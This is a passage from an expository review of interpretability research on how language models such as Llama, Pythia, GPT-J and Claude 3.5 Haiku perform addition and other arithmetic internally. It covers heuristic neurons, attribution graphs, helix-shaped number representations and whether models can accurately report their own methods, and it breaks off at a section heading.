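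A faithfulness of 96% means that the circuit keeps the right answer's logit close to the highest logit, not that it gets 96% of the answers right. For example, suppose the right answer has a logit of 19.6, a wrong one has 20, and $NL(\emptyset)$ is 0.5. Then $NL(c)$ is 0.98 and faithfulness is 0.96, but the model gives the wrong answer.

To find where the answer first appears, the researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict it from the model's activity at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, from about the middle of the network onwards. In that half of the network the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so the MLPs must produce the answer.

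Only a few of the neurons in these MLPs matter much. When the researchers kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the rest at their averages, faithfulness stayed high. This amounts to 3,200 neurons for each operation across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for one operation are unique to it. These neurons still depend on the attention heads and the first MLP layer for information about the two numbers.

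### Five types of heuristic

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many plots showed recognizable patterns, such as stripes or bands, which the researchers sorted into five types. The examples come from Llama3-8B.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in some interval | subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 |
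| Modulo | a number leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with answers divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | a number has certain digits in certain places | additions with a 6 in the tens place of the answer |
| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | subtractions such as 75−75, where it favors 0 |
| Multi-result | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers | divisions with the answer 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

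The first three types can apply either to the answer or to one of the numbers in the problem. Multi-result heuristics occur only in division. A neuron can belong to several types at once. For instance, one that responds to additions with answers in the 250s fits both a range and a digit pattern.

Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers and raises the logits of answers that fit. The neuron for answers in the 250s is direct, and the ten number tokens whose logits it raises most are 250 to 259. An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the numbers, which isn't enough to determine the answer. One such neuron responds when the first number in an addition is small, but the tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small numbers. It probably provides information to later layers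 rather than promoting particular answers itself.

Indirect heuristics give the combination of heuristics some order, although the paper calls it "unordered". A neuron in layer 24 can use information from a neuron in layer 16, but not the reverse. Only the last step is unordered, because the contributions to a logit have the same sum in any order.

A neuron labeled "answers from 150 to 180" must also do some arithmetic. The model's input contains 226 and 68 but not their difference, 158, so a neuron that responds to the size of the answer must already combine the two numbers. It could estimate the range by roughly comparing their sizes, but recognizing that the answer ends in 8 takes a more exact calculation. The neurons therefore do parts of the subtraction themselves, which is also consistent with a rival interpretation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports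 the view that such neurons work together as a single addition mechanism.

### How small contributions add up to 158

Nikankin and colleagues use 226−68 as their running example. This prompt activates the neuron for answers from 150 to 180 along with several others, and each slightly raises the logit of 158. The next table shows how this could work with four neurons and five possible answers, using real types of heuristic but invented numbers.

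| The neuron favors answers that | 148 | 152 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie between 150 and 180 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| are even | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| end in 8 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| have a 5 in the tens place | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total added to the logit | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability | 7% | 18% | 7% | 50% | 18% |

Every neuron favors at least three of the five answers, and 158 is the only answer that all four favor. Its lead is small, but more neurons of the same kinds would widen it. With three neurons in each row instead of one, the probability of 158 would be 91%.

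In the same example, if a researcher removes the range neuron, 158 still comes first, with 45%, but if they remove the neuron for answers ending in 8, 158 ties with 152. Losing one type of heuristic should therefore make some answers wrong and leave others correct.

### Removing the neurons

Before testing this, Nikankin and colleagues needed an automatic way to label thousands of neurons. Suppose a heuristic fits 5,000 prompts. Their program finds the 5,000 prompts to which a neuron responds most strongly, and if at least 60% of them fit the heuristic, the program gives the neuron that label. For a direct heuristic, the program also takes into account how much the neuron favors the right answer to each prompt. It labeled 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the rest.

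The 60% threshold is strict for narrow patterns and lenient for broad ones. Half of the addition prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unaffected by whether that number is even would still overlap with that heuristic by about 50% by chance. Answers between 250 and 260 are much rarer, so a 60% overlap with that pattern is strong evidence. The researchers chose the threshold by checking by hand how many labels seemed wrong or missing, but the 91% still includes both convincing labels and weaker ones.

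Labeling the neurons does not establish that they produce the answer, so the researchers set all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero. They then tested 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less.

An average drop of 29 points could arise in two ways. The model might combine many heuristics on every prompt, so that losing one type causes errors only in close cases. Or it might use one heuristic for each prompt, much as a child uses one strategy for each problem, and the researchers happened to remove the one in use about three times in ten. We can't tell which from the average, just as Siegler couldn't tell from average times which strategies children used.

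But the heuristics rule out the second explanation in most cases. Many numbers are even or lie between 150 and 180, so no such heuristic is enough to produce 158. A model that has only range, remainder and digit heuristics therefore has to combine them, whereas a child who counts on from the larger number needs no other strategy to reach the answer. The exceptions are special cases such as 75−75, where a single neuron for identical numbers is enough to give the answer 0.

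In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off by prompt instead of by heuristic. For each prompt that the model answered correctly, they listed the heuristics that fit it and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit the prompt. This held in all four models and was especially clear in Llama3-70B.

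This is good evidence that the answer depends on the neurons whose labels fit the prompt. But the comparison favored this result. Neurons whose heuristics fit a prompt are usually active on it, while many of the others are nearly inactive, and switching off a nearly inactive neuron changes little. The same result would also appear if the neurons were parts of one larger procedure, since removing those parts would stop the procedure from working too.

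### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B gets 97% of the additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues contrast this with a genuine algorithm, which in theory would work on all of them. They considered whether a bag of heuristics fails on a prompt because too few heuristics fit it, or because enough fit but support the right answer too weakly.

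"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had patterns that fit the prompts it got wrong, so the errors were not due to a shortage of heuristics. But the neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts. Some neurons fail to respond to a prompt that fits their pattern. Others respond but add little to the logit of the correct answer.

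The difference was small, and the total contribution to the right answer does not alone determine the output. A model picks the number with the highest logit, so contributions to wrong answers matter just as much. The model fails if the neurons add 10 to the right answer and 11 to a wrong one, but succeeds if they add only 9 to the right answer and 7 to its closest competitor. Comparing each right answer with its strongest competitor would be a better test of the explanation.

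It would be even better to predict which mistakes a model makes. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for a different task. They asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model that converted both to the same unit would compare 1.1 with 1.2. If a model relied on heuristics instead, they might favor different answers, because 110 is the larger number but the meter is the larger unit.

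The second description fits better. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly the model Qwen3-4B-Base prefers one answer to the other when it compares metric lengths. On close comparisons, where one length is at most about 1.6 times the other, which number is larger and which unit is larger together explained 76% of the variance, while the true difference in length explained 2%. These two cues are heuristics in the everyday sense, since they often point to the right answer and mislead in predictable cases. A similar study of arithmetic would have to predict, for example, that a model that gets 226−68 wrong will output 168 rather than 157.

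### How the heuristics develop during training

The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from many points in its training. This let Nikankin and colleagues trace its heuristics back from the finished model, at 143,000 training steps, to step 23,000, at intervals of 10,000 steps. The copy from step 23,000 was the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well.

They first asked when the final heuristics appeared. For each labeled neuron in the finished model, they checked whether it already had the same label in earlier copies. Some did at step 23,000, and the share grew gradually after that.

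The gradual curve averages thousands of neurons, so each neuron could still have changed suddenly, just as a class average can hide abrupt changes in individual children.

Other evidence points to gradual learning, at least in how models represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how well a model's internal activity reflects the remainders of numbers after division by 2, 5 and 10, and found that this improved smoothly from the start of ordinary training on text. Small networks trained only on arithmetic can behave differently. In one experiment with three-digit addition, a network suddenly became good at new sums after long training, while another that differed only in its random starting point never did.

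Pythia also used some heuristics during training that it later dropped, but they mattered less than the ones it kept. The researchers found that, on average, 79% of the heuristics' total effect at each stage came from neurons that kept their role until the end of training.

Finally, Nikankin and colleagues checked whether Pythia had used a different method before the heuristics. If it had, it should have been able to answer at that stage without the neurons that fit a prompt. They repeated the removal experiment on every copy, with 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Switching off 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On their project page, they conclude that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely.

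The conclusion covers training only from step 23,000, which is 16% of the way through. Before then, Pythia may have used some other method, perhaps memorizing a few common sums. Pythia is also poor at arithmetic. The finished model gets 30% of additions right and only 4% of subtractions. Its 75% on division is inflated because half of those problems have the answer 0. The researchers therefore tracked heuristics in a model that usually adds incorrectly, and a better model might develop differently. Repeating the study on Llama would require copies of it saved during training.

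Even so, the Pythia results roughly parallel the changes in children's strategies. Children gradually shift from one complete method to another, while Pythia seems to use the same kind of mechanism throughout the period studied, with changes in its parts.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

All these experiments used bare symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the same neurons work when the arithmetic is written as a word problem or a line of Python code. They used three Llama models, including Llama-3-8B. The format makes a large difference to these models' accuracy. On a set of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 97% right as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

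Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked for neurons that all three shared. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Further down the ranking, neurons were more likely to matter for only one format. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers, the model retained most of its ability, provided they kept enough of them. The ability quickly disappeared when they switched those neurons off. Random sets of the same size had neither effect.

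The researchers then tried to repair the model's mistakes. They picked problems that the model solved when written as code or as a story but got wrong when written in symbols. During the failed attempt, they replaced the activity of the shared neurons with their activity from the successful one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Doing it for randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

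The researchers conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons for each format. The repair supports this but does not explain what put the neurons in the wrong state. By the time a model has solved a problem written as code, its direct heuristics already promote the right answer, so copying their activity also copies much of that answer. The original fault could occur earlier, for instance in the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the last position.

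It is less clear that each shared neuron has the same function in every format. Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' method to label the shared neurons, then grouped the labels into families, such as ranges of the answer or remainders of one of the numbers. A neuron can belong to several families, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats.

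| Operation | Exact agreement in Llama-3-8B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Exact agreement is a strict test, because a neuron that belongs to two families on symbols and only one of them on code fails even though half of its labels match. Naganna and colleagues therefore also calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of families that two formats share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.75 for pairs of formats, far above chance.

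Part of the disagreement may come from the labeling. A neuron whose activity overlaps with a pattern by 61% on symbols and 59% on code loses its label even though its behavior has barely changed. But some neurons may respond to different things in different formats. For addition, 167 shared neurons had a label for the range of one of the numbers on problems written in symbols, but only 96 did on those written in code. The evidence that the same neurons take part in all three formats is therefore stronger than the evidence that "range" or "remainder" describes what each of them always does.

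### Limits of the account

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognize. The model's computation may not divide into those types. A neuron that seems to combine two heuristics might implement a single one that has no simple name, and the 9% of important neurons without a label may implement heuristics that nobody thought to look for.

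*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* raises a related problem. One can break almost any computation, including a proper algorithm, into heuristics if the bag is large enough. Researchers will also tend to find simple rules first, because they are easier to find than complicated structures. The removal experiments show that the labeled neurons matter, but not that a list of separate heuristics best describes what the neurons do together.

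The circuits also come from prompts that the models answered correctly. The researchers chose these to reduce noise, as did Naganna and colleagues. This is reasonable for studying how a model gets a sum right, but less useful for understanding what happens when it gets one wrong. For Pythia's subtractions, the correct prompts are a small and probably unusual minority.

Finally, the four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas people work with separate digits when they add on paper. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might work differently. Such a model also has a different task, since to answer 347+231 it only has to produce the 5 first, while Llama must produce all of 578 in one pass.

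Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B, just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. They searched for neurons that respond to the digits in a particular place. They found many for the hundreds digit throughout the later layers, a group for the tens digit that faded after a few layers, and no group for the units digit. They suggest that the model uses the tens only to determine whether they carry over into the hundreds, and computes the remaining digits in later passes. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would be of little use at that point, because those answers all start with the same digit.

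## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and what it says it did

Nikankin and colleagues identified which neurons matter for a sum and which numbers they respond to, but learned much less about how the neurons feed into one another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced such connections for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

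### A more readable stand-in for the model

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a "replacement model" in which up to 30 million units, called features, replace the neurons of the MLP layers. They trained the features to reproduce the MLPs' output, with a penalty for using many features at once. In the largest version, about 235 features are active on an average token. Many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

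For a given prompt, the researchers then work out how strongly each active feature drives later ones. The input to a feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier part $s$ of the network and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in an "attribution graph". Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep those that matter most for the answer and group similar features by hand.

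To label the features involved in addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a square grid, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum, such as 40+52, 41+51 and 42+50, lie on a diagonal. A feature that responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 shows up as 100 evenly spaced dots.

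### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the main steps for 36+59.

| Step | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to one of the numbers | add something near 57 | add a number ending in 9 |
| Combine both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
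| Respond to the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Neither path alone is enough to find the sum, because several numbers are near 92 and twenty possible sums of two numbers below 100 end in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is seven away.

The estimate can be quite rough. Among numbers with the right last digit, the one closest to the estimate is the correct answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. For 36+59, any estimate between 90 and 100 would work. The model adds up contributions to logits instead of searching for the closest number, but this range gives an idea of the precision it needs.

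Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would be too crude. For 36+59 it gives 40+60 = 100, which is halfway between 95 and 105, the two nearest numbers ending in 5. For 34+54 it gives 30+50 = 80, and the closest number ending in 8 is 78 instead of 88. The features for size therefore have to be finer than tens, as labels such as "near 36" suggest. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path with precision between that of the two in the table.

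In the school method, a child has to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and a child who forgets gets 85. The two paths in the graph don't need this step because the estimate is of the full sum, which already includes the 10 that carrying would add.

### Why the model looks up pairs of digits

The features that combine the two numbers are called lookup features, because they work like entries in an addition table. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model, like many people, has memorized the table for one-digit numbers.

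Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't skip this step. A feature adds an input from the first number, $u$, to an input from the second, $v$, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Suppose a feature is meant to respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. It must then be active for both 1+4 and 2+3:

$$u(1)+v(4) > \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u(2)+v(3) > \theta$$

Adding these together and rearranging gives

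$$[u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)] > 2\theta$$

At least one of the brackets must exceed $\theta$, so the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which adds up to 5. A feature can recognize a particular pair in one step, but recognizing every pair with the same sum takes a second step. For sums ending in 5, the model has to combine ten pairs of last digits, from 0+5 to 9+6.

The lookup features therefore feed the features for the sum, much as indirect heuristics feed later neurons in Llama. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with Nikankin and colleagues'. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers, and the features for size and last digit each push the output toward numbers with that size or last digit.

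A lookup feature resembles a child's retrieval, since both go straight from a pair of numbers to a stored result. But a child who recalls that 6+9 is 15 has finished the problem, while the model combines the stored 5 with other contributions, including an estimate of the sum's size, in the same forward pass.

### Changing the digits from inside

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. They took groups of features and set each feature's activity to the negative of its usual value, a stronger intervention than switching it off.

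| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The output spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | The output spreads over a wider range |

In the first two rows, the last digit changes but the 9 in the tens place stays the same. Reversing the feature for 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

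It is less clear what determines the wrong digit. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the answer 98, but by the same reasoning the second answer should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

A later experiment produced a digit that the researchers could predict. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign, including an astronomical table where a measurement starts at minute 6 and similar measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the publication year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959+36 = 1995. The text doesn't mention 1959 or 1960, but the graph contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

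When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted the year 1998 instead of 1995. The model evidently uses the same lookup feature for plain sums and for dates. It can also use a result without stating it. For (4+5)×3, the features for 4+5 push toward the answer 9, but because more of the problem remains, they also feed into later features that lead to 27.

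### How far to trust the graph

The researchers chose 36+59 and their other examples because the method worked on them. They say it gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The features reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, with a normalized error of 21.7% in the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret to make the final output match the model's exactly. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moves between tokens but not why.

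The replacement model can also merge steps, because each feature can write to every later layer and so replace a long chain of features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version whose features write to only one layer showed a chain of seven steps, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. An addition graph might therefore make the computation look shallower than it is. The interventions partly guard against this error, because changing the original model's activity affected one path without affecting the other.

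Ameisen and colleagues saw the same structure, less clearly, in a smaller model with 18 layers. Baeumel and colleagues also found digit-specific groups of neurons in a wide range of models, though this result supports the separate treatment of the last digit more than it supports the rough estimate.

### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36+59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced the answer, 95, in this conversation and found the same set of features as when the prompt was only the sum, so the conversational wording had not led the model to use a different method.

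The explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6+9 ends in 5. But the explanation leaves out the estimate and adds a carry that doesn't appear in the graph. So Dehaene and Naccache (2026) go slightly too far in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* when they write that such a report has little to do with how the model reached the result.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, but it learns to add as training adjusts its connections until it predicts the right numbers, without showing it a method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that Claude seems to be "unaware" of its own strategies.

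Claude may simply have justified its answer, because a justification is what usually follows the question "how did you get that?" People often ask this because they want to check an answer, and carrying the one shows that 36+59 is 95. The reply would still not be an accurate report of how Claude did the addition, but the question would have been a poor test of what the model can report.

Some children make a similar mistake, saying they counted from one when they had just used the min strategy. But Siegler's solution times mostly supported children's reports, whereas the test of Claude involved one sum and one explanation. A comparable test would need many sums that the model solves in different ways, to see whether its explanations change with its method.

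Dehaene and Naccache point out that human introspection is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step computations, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. A child who counts "nine, ten, eleven" can notice each number, while Claude produces 95 in a single forward pass. Claude may be more like an adult who answers 3+2 in under a second and who, if the Geneva group is right, may also sincerely misreport her method.

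### What later models can report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's description of itself as introspection only if it is accurate and depends causally on the internal state it describes. The model must also register that state internally rather than infer it from its earlier output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection. Claude's account of carrying is inaccurate, and anyone who saw only "36+59 = 95" could have written it.

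Accurate reports can be misleading as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models. It also describes an experiment that trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as condos or refrigerators, for imaginary customers. The model's reports of how heavily it weighed each attribute correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, but these reports concerned a stable habit rather than the steps of one calculation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can be trained to describe their internal mechanisms too.

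In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) find, for each word, the pattern of internal activity that makes a model more likely to say that word later. When a word's pattern is active, the model is ready to report the word, even if it never does. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4+17)×2+7 without writing anything down, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in turn, each in a later layer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can also do silent arithmetic during another task. While it copied a sentence about a painting and worked out 3²−2, the pattern for "nine" appeared first, then the one for "seven".

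These models may therefore be able to report the intermediate results of a long calculation. That is different from explaining how they got from 4+17 to 21, the kind of question Claude 3.5 Haiku answered wrongly. Similarly, people may be able to list the steps of a long sum without being able to say how they recalled each fact.

What a model can report also depends on the task. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude continued a passage and broke its lines at the right width, which requires tracking their length. No numbers appeared among the reportable patterns, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude might likewise add small numbers outside the reportable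 part of its activity. In their experiments, swapping number words often failed to change the result of a calculation, but this may be because their method represents small numbers badly.

None of these experiments compares a model's account of an addition with a trace of the same addition. Dalton (2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*) comes closer to the disputed step by looking for carries inside Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers published copies from several stages of training. Simple classifiers could detect carries from the model's internal activity, so a model may represent a carry even if an attribution graph doesn't show one. But Dalton could not show that the model uses this information. In 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, copying the activity from one problem into the other never produced the complete answer that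 the changed carry should have given.

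## The case that the neurons carry out one addition algorithm

Some researchers think a single procedure underlies the heuristics in Llama, which Nikankin and colleagues call a bag because they found no such procedure. In their view, a neuron that favors even answers and a neuron that favors answers ending in 2 are parts of the same calculation, and they look like separate rules only when studied one at a time. In the leading candidate for this calculation, the model represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation.

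### Adding by rotation

A clock adds this way. If the hour hand points to 9 and moves forward four hours, it points to 1, which is correct except that the clock doesn't record full turns. A Fourier feature is a position on a circle of this kind. Its period, $T$, is how many numbers fit into one full turn. The number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, which a network can store as two values:

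$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With a period of 10, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 share a position, so the feature gives the last digit. With a period of 2, the feature only separates odd numbers from even ones.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles, because

$$\frac{2\pi a}{T} + \frac{2\pi b}{T} = \frac{2\pi (a+b)}{T}$$

One of the prompts that Feucht and colleagues gave to Llama-3.1-8B was "four hours after 18:00", which corresponds to the sum 18+4. The table shows this calculation step by step, with full turns of 360° subtracted from the angles.

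| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

These four circles still leave 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 as possible answers below 100. Feucht and colleagues also found circles with periods of 50 and 100 in the model. On the circle with a period of 50, 22 shares its position with 72 and 122 but with none of the other four candidates, so only 22 remains.

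The circle of 100 could identify any number below 100 by itself, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The shorter periods separate them more clearly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a small transformer trained on clock arithmetic uses several circles at once. It starts from the angle of the sum and turns back by the angle of each possible answer $c$. The right answer leads back to the starting point on every circle. One can score the candidates accordingly:

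$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

The next table applies this formula to 18+4, giving every circle equal weight.

| Candidate | T=2 | T=5 | T=10 | T=20 | T=50 | T=100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 21 or 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 12 or 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 2 or 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |

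With only the circle of 100, 22 would score 0.002 higher than 21, so a tiny error could reverse their order. With all six circles, 22 scores at least 2.5 higher than every other number below 100.

### A helix in three models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied a version of GPT-2 with extra training in addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), they reported that models use features with long periods to approximate the size of an answer and features with short periods to determine properties such as whether it is even.

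Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without such training. On 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Pythia did much better than in Nikankin and colleagues' study, probably because the numbers were smaller and the prompt included an instruction to output only a number.

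In all three models, Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a straight line that runs from small numbers to large ones. A circle stretched out along a line forms a helix, like a spiral staircase. Their "generalized helix" has four circles and one line, so it describes each number $a$ with nine values:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

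The helix could describe the activity well even if the model didn't use it to add. To test whether it does, the researchers ran GPT-J on an addition problem and replaced its activity at the first number with the activity that the helix predicts for a different number. They then measured how much the logit of the new sum rose.

| What the researchers inserted | Largest rise in the logit |
|---|---|
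| The model's real activity for the new number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activity. It still worked for numbers the researchers had left out when fitting it. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the model's activity harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity at that position.

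### The "Clock" algorithm and its missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had first found in small networks trained on clock arithmetic. In GPT-J, it has four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position in the prompt.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last position.
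3. MLPs in layers 14–18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19–27, with some attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

Individual neurons fit this sequence. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough for it to answer 80% of the test prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall in waves as the numbers being added change, most often with the same four periods. Earlier neurons mainly respond to the two separate numbers, and later ones to their sum. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

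But they could not find how the model carries out the third step, which is the addition itself. A network that stores sines and cosines cannot simply add two angles. It could use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does something like this, but they could not isolate the calculation. Their experiments show that the helix for the sum appears after the helices for the two numbers. A collection of heuristics in layers 14–18 might produce the same helix, so this evidence doesn't rule out a bag.

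The Clock account also fits Llama less well than it fits the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama have patterns unlike those in GPT-J. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, and that the Clock may be "one method of an ensemble". For some tasks other than addition, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. The models' number representations therefore probably contain more than a helix.

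### Why the models are off by ten

Another clue is that when GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models of that period. In their test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always off by a multiple of 10 when they made an error. A person who loses count would more likely be off by one or two.

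The circles predict wrong answers that are off by 10. For 18+4, with only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the correct answer of 22 scores 4, while 12 and 32 each score 3.81 and 21 and 23 each score only 1.12. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J might instead be failing to carry. That would make its answers 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but its errors did not follow this pattern.

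A bag of heuristics could produce the same mistakes, though. If the neurons for the last digit are reliable and those for ranges are weak, the most common wrong answers will also end in the right digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think the circles help the model avoid worse errors. GPT-J's representation also contains an almost perfectly straight line for numbers from 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They tested how accurate the model would be if it added by combining positions on this line. For answers below 100, fewer than 20% of the sums were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

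### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

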